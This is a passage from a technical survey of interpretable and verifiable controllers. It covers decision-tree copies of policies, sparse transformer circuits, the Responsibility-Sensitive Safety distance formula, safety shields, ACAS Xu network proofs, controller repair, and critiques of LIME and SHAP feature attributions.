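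A single decision can be readable even in a huge tree. If the half-cheetah tree were perfectly balanced, each of its decisions would take only 12 or 13 comparisons. An engineer could then see why the robot moved a leg at a given moment, but would have to read other paths through the tree to predict what it would do in other positions.

Reading a small tree also doesn't reveal how it behaves over time. The 31-node Pong tree is short enough to study on paper, yet it took software to find the losing position. Once the software had found it, people could see what was wrong and fix the tree. Repairing one bad action in a neural network is much harder because the same weights affect many decisions.

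Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, tried to make copied trees small enough to read. They first allowed up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where a tree gives its action. These are some of the average scores before pruning:

| Task | Network | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
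| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree for LunarLander did better than its network, perhaps because the network had overfitted its training. But for the two running and walking robots, the trees lost about half of their networks' performance. Ringer and Tokic suspect that these trees were too small. Bastani and colleagues' half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its network's score. It had over four times as many nodes as a tree with 1,024 leaves, but its network was also much weaker.

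The most successful pruning method tested counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones and runs the policy again. If the average reward falls too far, it puts the nodes back. This reduced the CartPole tree to six leaves without loss of performance. For a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, a tree with 1,024 leaves achieved about 90% of the network's score and one with 32 leaves achieved 78%. A tree with 120 leaves achieved only 59%, and scores varied widely between runs, so it is hard to predict how much each cut will lower the score.

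This way of pruning is risky for safety-critical controllers because the least visited branches may handle emergencies, and König and colleagues' results show that an average score can hide rare failures. Ringer and Tokic proved nothing about the pruned trees. They acknowledge that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for readability, which they didn't test with users.

### Controllers written as programs

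A readable controller can also be an ordinary computer program. Earlier methods usually searched for programs in small special-purpose languages, sometimes using a trained network to guide the search. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) still uses one restricted language for 14 games, so that people can inspect and edit the resulting programs.

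*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) instead had a language model write controllers in Python. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, and the paddle kept arriving late. Given a record of the game, the model changed the target to the ball's height plus five times its vertical speed, and made the paddle line up more precisely. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game. Anyone who reads both versions can see what changed and why it helped.

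In three of six Atari games, these programs scored higher than a neural network trained for 20 million steps. The network scored higher in the other three, including Pong. Ahmed and colleagues scored each run by its best single game, so the results are better evidence of what the programs can achieve than of how reliably they do it. Still, they are a good reason not to assume the network must be better.

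The programs for simulated robots are harder to read. The language model writes formulas for quantities such as body posture, and a search procedure fits a table of weights that turns them into motor commands. With its program, the half-cheetah ran 212 metres. The humanoid robot typically ended up slightly behind where it started, and its score came from the reward for staying upright. All these programs receive object positions or joint angles, not pixels, so they too do not handle perception themselves.

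### How far this reaches for language models

There is no obvious decision tree to copy a language model into, because it doesn't choose between a few actions based on a few numbers. Researchers have instead tried to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

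For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, they then switched off as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining part is called a circuit. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first node to find the opening mark and copies its type.

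Another circuit computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict an error they had not built into the task.

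But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the level of the best models. A researcher also needed about a day to understand each of the three circuits the team studied closely. As an alternative, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with components that translate between the two. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed which mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. This early result is promising, but the sparse model is again a surrogate, so Rudin's objection to surrogates applies.

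Even in a sparse model, a readable circuit may not be the one the model uses. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then applied the same kind of pruning to the nonsense task of writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. In another test, the complete model chose the right pronoun in 81% of sentences where both people had the same gender, but many of the circuits extracted from it almost always got those sentences wrong. Drori attributes these problems to the pruning method rather than the sparse training.

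*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines individual weights rather than circuits. For each weight, a language model wrote a short program to predict where in a text the weight matters, and the researchers tested the prediction on new text. They found reliable descriptions for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained, and predicting when a weight matters doesn't fully explain what it does.

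The company Guide Labs disputes that making a model readable has to make it less capable. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that readability and capability both improve with scale if developers build interpretability into the training. The company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the Steerling-8B model links each piece of text it produces to concepts that people can understand, and performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data. But according to a GreaterWrong forum post about *Steerling-8B*, the concepts enter only at the last stage, and training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Guide Labs says users can strengthen or suppress a concept while the model is running, which suggests the concepts do have some effect. But if the forum post describes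 the design correctly, the network that chooses the concepts is still as hard to read as any other.

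## What can be proved about a controller that nobody can read?

Where no readable policy works well enough, engineers can keep the neural network and try to prove that its actions stay within a limit. They need an exact limit and a model of how the car or aircraft moves, but they don't need to know why the network acts as it does.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that test drives alone can't show that a self-driving car is safe enough. They estimate that human drivers in the United States have one fatal accident per million hours, and think the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and the test would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Even a million hours without a death would prove little, because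 a car that averages one fatal accident per million hours has about a 37% chance of driving that long without one.

### From a duty of care to a distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye propose a set of formulas called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The researchers break this duty into five common-sense rules, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind, and then turn the rules into mathematics.

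For two cars in one lane, they ask what could reasonably go wrong. The front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to react, may even be accelerating during that moment, and then brakes less hard than the front car. The distance it needs is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·a_own) − v_f² / (2·a_front),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a_acc is the rear car's highest acceleration, a_own is the least it will brake, and a_front is the most the front car will brake.

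Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car reacts within 0.5 seconds, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s².

- Before it reacts, the rear car covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
- It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
- The front car stops within 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
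- The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

The 2-second rule gives almost the same answer, 40 metres, but only by coincidence. At 30 m/s, RSS requires 79 metres and the 2-second rule 60. At 10 m/s, RSS requires 14 metres and the 2-second rule 20. If the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the car ahead is stationary, RSS requires 65.4 metres, while the 2-second rule gives 40.

A short proof shows that 40.4 metres is enough. The front car brakes harder, so once the two cars have the same speed, it is slower from then on and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both. To cover a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that whenever the distance falls below the limit, the rear car brakes by at least 4 m/s² after its reaction time, until the distance is safe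 again or it has stopped. Each dangerous period then begins exactly at the limit, where the calculation applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the safe distance rises to 45.4 metres. A car that kept to 40.4 metres would hit it at about 6 m/s, or 23 km/h, despite having followed the rule. The rear car cannot measure how hard the front car is able to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that their proof fails in this case. Assuming stronger brakes makes the guarantee safer but the driving more timid, and with no upper limit on braking, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They want regulators to set the values. Choosing between 8 and 10 requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which the proof does not provide.

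### Why a control loop needs a formula

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the condition in such a rule must be "instantly checkable" for a car to use it while moving, meaning it refers only to present quantities such as speeds and distances. The proof covers what happens later and is done once, in advance, so the car only has to check whether the condition holds now.

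A controller that runs ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision. The RSS formula uses two measured speeds and four constants in about a dozen arithmetic operations, so it takes the same short time at every step. The result is in metres, which the car can compare with its distance sensor's reading, and the required response is in m/s², which its brakes can carry out. The car would first have to interpret an instruction to "keep a safe distance", and a language model that reasons in text takes longer on some cases than others.

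The calculation also has to stay manageable in traffic. With RSS, the car calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest, so twenty vehicles take twenty times as much work as one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions with this in mind. If they had also required a car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, and it would need to consider all the vehicles together to resolve the conflict.

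### How a shield decides what to block

People worked out the RSS formula by hand for one kind of situation. A shield can get its limits from a computer search instead. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to build one:

1. Engineers write a simplified model of the world. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. They also write a specification, such as "no collision".
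2. A program calculates the risk of each situation, which is the probability of breaking the specification within a set number of steps even if the controller always takes the safest action.
3. From this it calculates the risk of each action, by averaging the risks of the situations the action could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
4. The engineers choose the highest risk they will accept.
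5. While the system runs, the shield blocks every action above that threshold, and the network chooses among the others.

In symbols, the risk of action a in situation s over h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · risk(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over every possible next situation s′. Suppose keeping the same speed leads to a situation with a risk of 1% nine times out of ten, and otherwise to one with a risk of 50%. The risk of the action is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. With a threshold of 5%, the shield blocks it. If every available action is above the threshold, this shield allows only the least risky one.

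The finished shield is a table, which had 232,216 entries for a simulated three-lane road. Engineers can prove properties of the table, but a person who looks up an entry learns only that the action is blocked. Rieder and colleagues therefore explain each block with up to three small trees. In their example, a car is at position 3 and an obstacle is at position 7, 4 metres ahead. Because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, the first tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that some actions are too risky. The second shows that only braking is allowed, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car kept its present speed, it would be at position 5 after one step, and even braking from there would end in a collision within two steps.

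This answers the kind of question people usually ask, such as why the car braked instead of carrying on. It also works with probabilities. In a game where a character crosses slippery ice, the third tree collects the most likely paths into a hole until their combined probability exceeds the threshold. For one blocked move, the paths had a combined probability of 8%, above the threshold of 7.5%.

For four versions of the simulated road, the trees had these numbers of nodes:

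| Road | Entries in the shield | One tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

Splitting the explanation helps a great deal when the speed can vary, but hardly at all when the speed is fixed. The trees match the shield in every situation, so Rudin's objection to explanations that are sometimes wrong doesn't apply to them. But they explain only which actions the shield allows, not why the network chooses one of them.

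The trees are also small partly because the researchers supplied quantities for them, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. For the hardest road, they say that another quantity would have made the first tree drastically smaller, but that finding it takes detailed knowledge of the task. They measured how understandable a tree is by its size and haven't yet tested the trees on users. Each tree took a second or more to compute, and one took 17 seconds. That is too slow to prevent a crash, but the block needs only a table lookup, and the explanation can come afterwards.

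### What the ACAS Xu proofs covered

A shield filters a network's actions without changing the network. Researchers have also proved properties of networks directly, most famously those for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft as input and scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict" (no turn needed).

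*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested these networks by searching for an input that would break a given rule. If the search shows that no such input exists, the rule holds for all the infinitely many inputs it covers. Each network has 300 nodes. A node is "off" and outputs zero if its input is negative; otherwise it is "on" and outputs its input unchanged. Once every node is fixed as on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex avoids most of them by letting nodes temporarily violate the on-off behaviour and correcting them as it searches. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off, only when a node needs repeated correction. Fixing about a tenth of the nodes this way often settled the rest.

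These are seven of the ten rules:

| Rule | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 each | Proved for all |
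| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished |
| If it is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

They proved the other three rules for one network each. The last refutation exposed a real fault, an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and they planned to retrain the network. The 35 refutations of the second rule were due to a mistake in the rule itself. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the team later decided that this was acceptable.

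The proofs for the first rule took about 110 hours of computing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses these networks as a benchmark, with 186 checks and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Katz and colleagues warn that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so they can't fully guarantee that its proofs are correct.

### Checking the network together with the aircraft

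Each of the ten rules applies to one piece of advice at a time. A network could obey the rule about an intruder directly ahead and still alternate between advising left and right turns until the aircraft collide. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such rules sanity checks and include the motion of the aircraft in the proof.

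They divide all possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a program finds every piece of advice the network might give anywhere inside it. They then calculate which cells the aircraft could be in one second later, and repeat this until no new cells appear. If none of the cells reached contains a near collision, defined here as a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, the system is safe for all time. As with König and colleagues' verifier for decision trees, the proof can fail even when the system is safe.

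Julian and Kochenderfer applied this to two simplified systems they had modelled on early versions of the real ones. The networks for vertical advice, which matched their table 94.9% of the time, were provably safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's acceleration was off by up to 5 ft/s². The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. In that case, the system could advise descending while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb. The aircraft would then pass the intruder's altitude, the system would reverse its advice, and the cycle could repeat. A rule against a second reversal restored the proof. The networks for turning were provably safe at one fixed pair of speeds, but not with position errors of up to 5%.

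In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the 45 networks that Katz and colleagues had tested. They worked backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from outside the system's range. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid so that they only had to run the networks on a finite number of inputs. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

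They usually found a collision in under a minute, even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed the advice instantly and an intruder flying straight ahead. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Correct proofs about single pieces of advice had not made the aircraft safe.

Random testing would have missed the more unusual cases. In encounters at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. Across 150 million simulations, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches of 1.5 million simulations produced no collisions.

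Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, which took 3.7 million cases and 32 minutes. The proof doesn't cover the original networks, but engineers could make it apply by building the rounding step into the aircraft. Bak and Tran note that the system would then behave like a large lookup table, which the networks were meant to replace. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a compromise for the same family of systems, in which the aircraft checks a stored table first and uses the network only if the table doesn't cover the situation.

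### Repairing a controller that fails

When a proof fails, blocking the last action before the crash may not prevent it. Suppose a car is closing on another at 10 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to avoid a collision, so once the gap is 10 metres, it is too late to brake. The controller's mistake came earlier, and retraining the network to correct it could introduce new mistakes elsewhere.

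Adding one node was enough to repair the decision tree for Pong. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) similarly repair learned controllers that divide all situations into cells and take one action in each. Their program, ReachECO, calculates which states the system could reach. If it finds a possible safety violation, it looks for a different action in the step before it. If none helps, it goes back another step and tries again. Two repairs may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then looks for a combination of actions that satisfies every repair. The actions in all other cells stay the same.

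They repaired five cruise controllers and proved that each would stay safe indefinitely behind a car moving at constant speed. The program was given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the possible correction. It took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the controller's behaviour. The repaired controllers also scored better on the task they had been trained for. Further training aimed at safety took 47 seconds and changed 41%, and none of the resulting controllers was completely safe even in tests.

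Another controller, for a simulated car, had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the proof attempt found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells removed it. Kresse and colleagues accept that the violation may have been a false alarm caused by approximations in the calculation, but the repair was so small that a false alarm would do little harm.

These methods work only for small systems. Kresse and colleagues say the most important remaining challenge is scaling to more variables. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a new proof method on a cruise controller that has five layers of 20 nodes and receives speeds and distances as numbers. Nobody has a comparable proof for a network that drives from camera images, so a shield or a formula such as RSS is more realistic for such networks.

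### Does the proof hold on a real road?

A proof covers only a model, and real driving can differ from it. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, raise this objection in detail, although they support RSS and one of them worked for Intel, which helped develop it. A car's braking depends on its tyres, its brake temperature, and the slope and curve of the road. If wet tyres reduce its braking from 4 to 3 m/s², the safe distance in the example rises from 40.4 to 58.8 metres. The front car may have better brakes than the ones its manufacturer fitted. Sensors are never exact, and a long enough series of bad readings is always possible.

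Assuming the worst about everything would restore the guarantee, but a car that always allowed for an icy hill would be too slow for anyone to want. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as dry and level motorway, and proving the car safe in each. The car could still misidentify the conditions it is in, and they don't claim otherwise, but the approach is sensible because engineers can measure how often a car mistakes ice for a dry road.

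Hasuo replies instead that if a car obeyed the rule and still crashed, one of the assumptions must have been false, and investigators can look for it. For example, recordings might show that the front car braked at 10 m/s². An explanation such as "the truck was too close" wouldn't give them a specific assumption to check. Finding the false assumption helps decide who was responsible, though it comes too late to protect the passengers. Engineers can also look for false assumptions before a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* describes monitors, derived from the formal model, that measure how well a simulation agrees with it. When the two disagree, engineers can correct the model.

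But people can only check the assumptions they know they made. Koopman and colleagues found that the RSS formula fails when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, and this time the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. Yet during the reaction time and the first moments of braking, the gap shrinks by 1.9 metres, so a car following at 1 metre would crash. The original proof assumes that the front car brakes harder, but the result doesn't list this as a condition. Hasuo later stated the assumption explicitly, and Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover the missing case.

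Perception is the biggest gap. The formula can't protect a pedestrian whom the cameras miss, because there is no distance to put into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing systems to look for every object. If each system missed a dangerous object once in 32,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. They say about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate such a design. Both figures depend on the misses being independent, but fog or an unusual vehicle might cause both systems to miss an object at once.

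Proofs about networks that read images have a similar problem. One task in the 2026 competition is to prove that a network still recognises a handwritten digit after a second network has altered the image. The proof covers only the alterations that the second network can produce, which may not include the effects of a dirty lens.

Sometimes there is no usable model, for example because a manufacturer won't reveal how its robot works. An inspector can then only watch what the robot does. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) translate safety rules from plain language into temporal logic and calculate how strongly each recorded run satisfies or violates them. This can show that a robot breaks a rule, but not that it never will. After they used the results to retrain a racing-game driver and a mobile robot, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose by 43.8% on average. However, the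 worst violation became less severe for only three of the six rules, and the worst case usually matters most for a safety rule.

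## Can numerical explanations mislead as badly as verbal ones?

A proof about a controller comes with an exact statement of what it covers, but most numerical explanations of AI decisions are much less explicit. The usual kind is a *feature attribution*, a list of scores for how much each input contributed to one output. The best-known methods for computing these scores, LIME and SHAP, can give different results for the same decision, and people often think the scores measure things that neither method measures.

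A very simple controller makes it possible to check numerical explanations. Suppose a car brakes if it is moving and either its camera or its radar reports an obstacle. The output is x₁ and (x₂ or x₃), where x₁ is 1 if the car is moving, x₂ is 1 if the camera reports an obstacle, and x₃ is 1 if the radar does. When the car is moving and only the camera reports an obstacle, the inputs are 1, 1, 0, and the car brakes.

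### LIME fits a simple formula near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any model's prediction without looking inside the model:

1. Make many variations of the input by randomly removing or changing parts of it, such as words in a text.
2. Run the model on each variation.
3. Give each variation the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. With σ = 1, a variation at distance 0.5 has a weight of 0.78, and one at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.
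4. Fit a linear formula with few terms to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

The braking rule has only eight possible combinations of inputs, so one can try them all. If all eight have the same weight, the actual input values score 0.75 (moving), 0.25 (camera) and −0.25 (radar). If σ is so small that only variations with a single change matter, the scores are 1, 1 and 0. Both sets are correct. The first gives average effects over all situations, and the second gives the effect of changing one input in the current situation. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell which of these effects they measure.

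LIME can still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was right about 94% of the time on posts held back for testing. The highest-scoring words in one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers used these scores to decide what to check in the training data, and a count confirmed the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

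They also acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case in question. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. In the braking example with equal weights, the fitted formula gives 0.75 for the actual inputs, although the true output is 1.

### SHAP divides the output among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide what a team has earned among its members. Here the members are the inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in the set S keep their actual values and the rest vary over some background of typical cases. If F is the set of all inputs, the score of input i is

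φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S.

The formula is easier to follow as a game of revealing the inputs one by one. Suppose the background is uniform, so that all eight combinations are equally likely. The car brakes in three of them, and the average output before anything is known is 0.375. If the first thing revealed is that the radar reports nothing, the average falls to 0.25, and the radar's contribution is −0.125. Revealing that the car is moving raises it to 0.5, and revealing the camera's report raises it to 1. The Shapley value is an input's average contribution over all possible orders:

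| Order of revealing | Moving | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, camera, radar | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moving, radar, camera | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Camera, moving, radar | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Camera, radar, moving | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Radar, moving, camera | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| Radar, camera, moving | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.29 | −0.08 |

The three scores add up to 0.625, which is exactly the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average of 0.375. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They add two others: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes more. Their main theorem is that only Shapley values have all three properties. (The formula printed in that theorem can break local accuracy, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) shows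 with a case where the scores add up to 1 instead of 2. The standard formula above doesn't have this fault.)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that Shapley values are unique only once somebody has chosen v, although this theorem makes them sound like the one correct answer. If missing inputs take the values of a parked car with no obstacle reports, the scores in the braking example become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If they take the values of a moving car with both sensors reporting an obstacle, all three scores are 0, because that car brakes too and there is no difference to divide.

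Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets S, so SHAP estimates the scores from a sample of them. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses a weighted linear fit much like LIME's, with weights derived from the Shapley formula. It usually fills in missing values as if the inputs were independent, so the model may be run on combinations that never occur in reality.

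### Minimal sufficient reasons

A different kind of explanation, a *minimal sufficient reason*, is a set of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are. Removing any input from the set would lose that guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call it an abductive explanation and read it as a rule that if these inputs have these values, the model gives this output.

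In the braking example, {moving, camera} is sufficient because the car will brake whatever the radar reports. Neither input is enough alone. The set {moving, radar} isn't sufficient either, because the car wouldn't brake if the camera also reported nothing. So {moving, camera} is the only minimal sufficient reason, and it doesn't include the radar. If both sensors had reported an obstacle, there would have been two such reasons, one for each sensor.

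Yet the radar's Shapley value is −0.08. The negative score reflects that someone who knows only that the radar reports nothing should lower their estimate of the chance of braking from 37.5% to 25%. This doesn't contradict the sufficient reason, which shows that the car would have braked in this situation even with a broken radar. An engineer would be wrong to take −0.08 to mean that the radar had weakened the braking, or that a radar report would have strengthened it.

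The sufficient reason has limits too. It doesn't measure how much each input matters, so it can't show that movement matters more on average than the camera. It also has to hold for every combination of values for the other inputs, including impossible ones, which can make it longer than a person would find useful.

The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. A program can start with all the inputs and try to drop each one in turn, so 30 inputs need only 30 attempts, but each attempt requires a proof that no combination of values for the dropped inputs changes the output. Marques-Silva and Huang list computational complexity among the drawbacks of formal explanations, although fast methods exist for some types of model, such as decision trees. For a neural network, each attempt is the kind of problem Katz and colleagues solved for ACAS Xu, which can take hours even when the network is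 small.

The exact approach is practical for a small model. Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, used it to find the smallest change that would reverse a breast cancer prediction. Their model combined ten decision trees and used 30 measurements of each tumour. A logic solver searched for a different prediction within a small distance of the patient's values, and if it proved there was none, the program enlarged the distance by 1% and tried again. LIME and SHAP both ranked two measurements of "concave points" as highly important. The solver also showed that very small changes to these measurements were often enough to reverse the prediction. This gives a doctor a reason to repeat the measurements before relying on the prediction, which a high importance score alone does not.

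### When the decisive input scores zero

In the braking example, the radar at least gets the score closest to zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model whose two inputs SHAP ranks in the wrong order. Each input is 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when the second is 0.

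Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone guarantees the output, so changing the second would make no difference. But with a uniform background, the first scores 0 and the second 0.25. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75, and revealing the first input raises it by 0.25, to 1. If the second input is already known, the average is 1.25, and revealing the first lowers it by 0.25. These two changes average to 0, which is the first input's score. In another of their examples, the input that fixes the output again scores 0, while one that can't change it scores −0.5.

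Huang and Marques-Silva have pressed this objection since *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). An obvious defence, which they discuss in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), is that Shapley values and sufficient reasons measure different things. The defence is mathematically sound, since 0 is the correct average of +0.25 and −0.25, but it doesn't help the many people who would read a score of 0 as "this input didn't matter". The examples above are tiny and were built to make the point. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* also reports misleading scores for some publicly available classifiers, but these had to be simple enough for exact calculation.

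The critics no longer want to abandon Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) and later papers attribute the problem to the choice of v and propose replacements. Suppose v(S) is 1 if the inputs in S guarantee the output and 0 if they don't. The scores in the braking example are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and in the two-input example they are 1 and 0. These scores show much better which inputs settled the output, but every v(S) now requires a proof, so the corrected scores are hard to compute, as sufficient reasons are.

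### Scores can't show what a change would do

People often want to use a feature attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a broad class of methods, the scores alone can't guarantee a better answer than guessing.

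The theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the output and the background average. Second, if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a reference case to the actual one.

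The problem arises even with a single input. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval based on income alone, and the average over the background data is 50%. Income then scores +0.1. Around the applicant's present salary, the chance of approval might rise with income in one model and fall in another. Both models can still have the same average, because they can also differ at salaries far from the applicant's. Income scores +0.1 in both, so the applicant can't tell from the score whether earning more would help.

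If a way of reading the scores is guaranteed to recognise rising models at least 70% of the time, it can't be guaranteed to recognise falling ones more than 30% of the time, which is no better than flipping a biased coin. The theorem requires inputs that vary continuously, background data that includes cases some distance from the one being explained, and a type of model flexible enough to behave differently for different inputs. Neural networks normally meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and for them the scores reveal the effect of a change.

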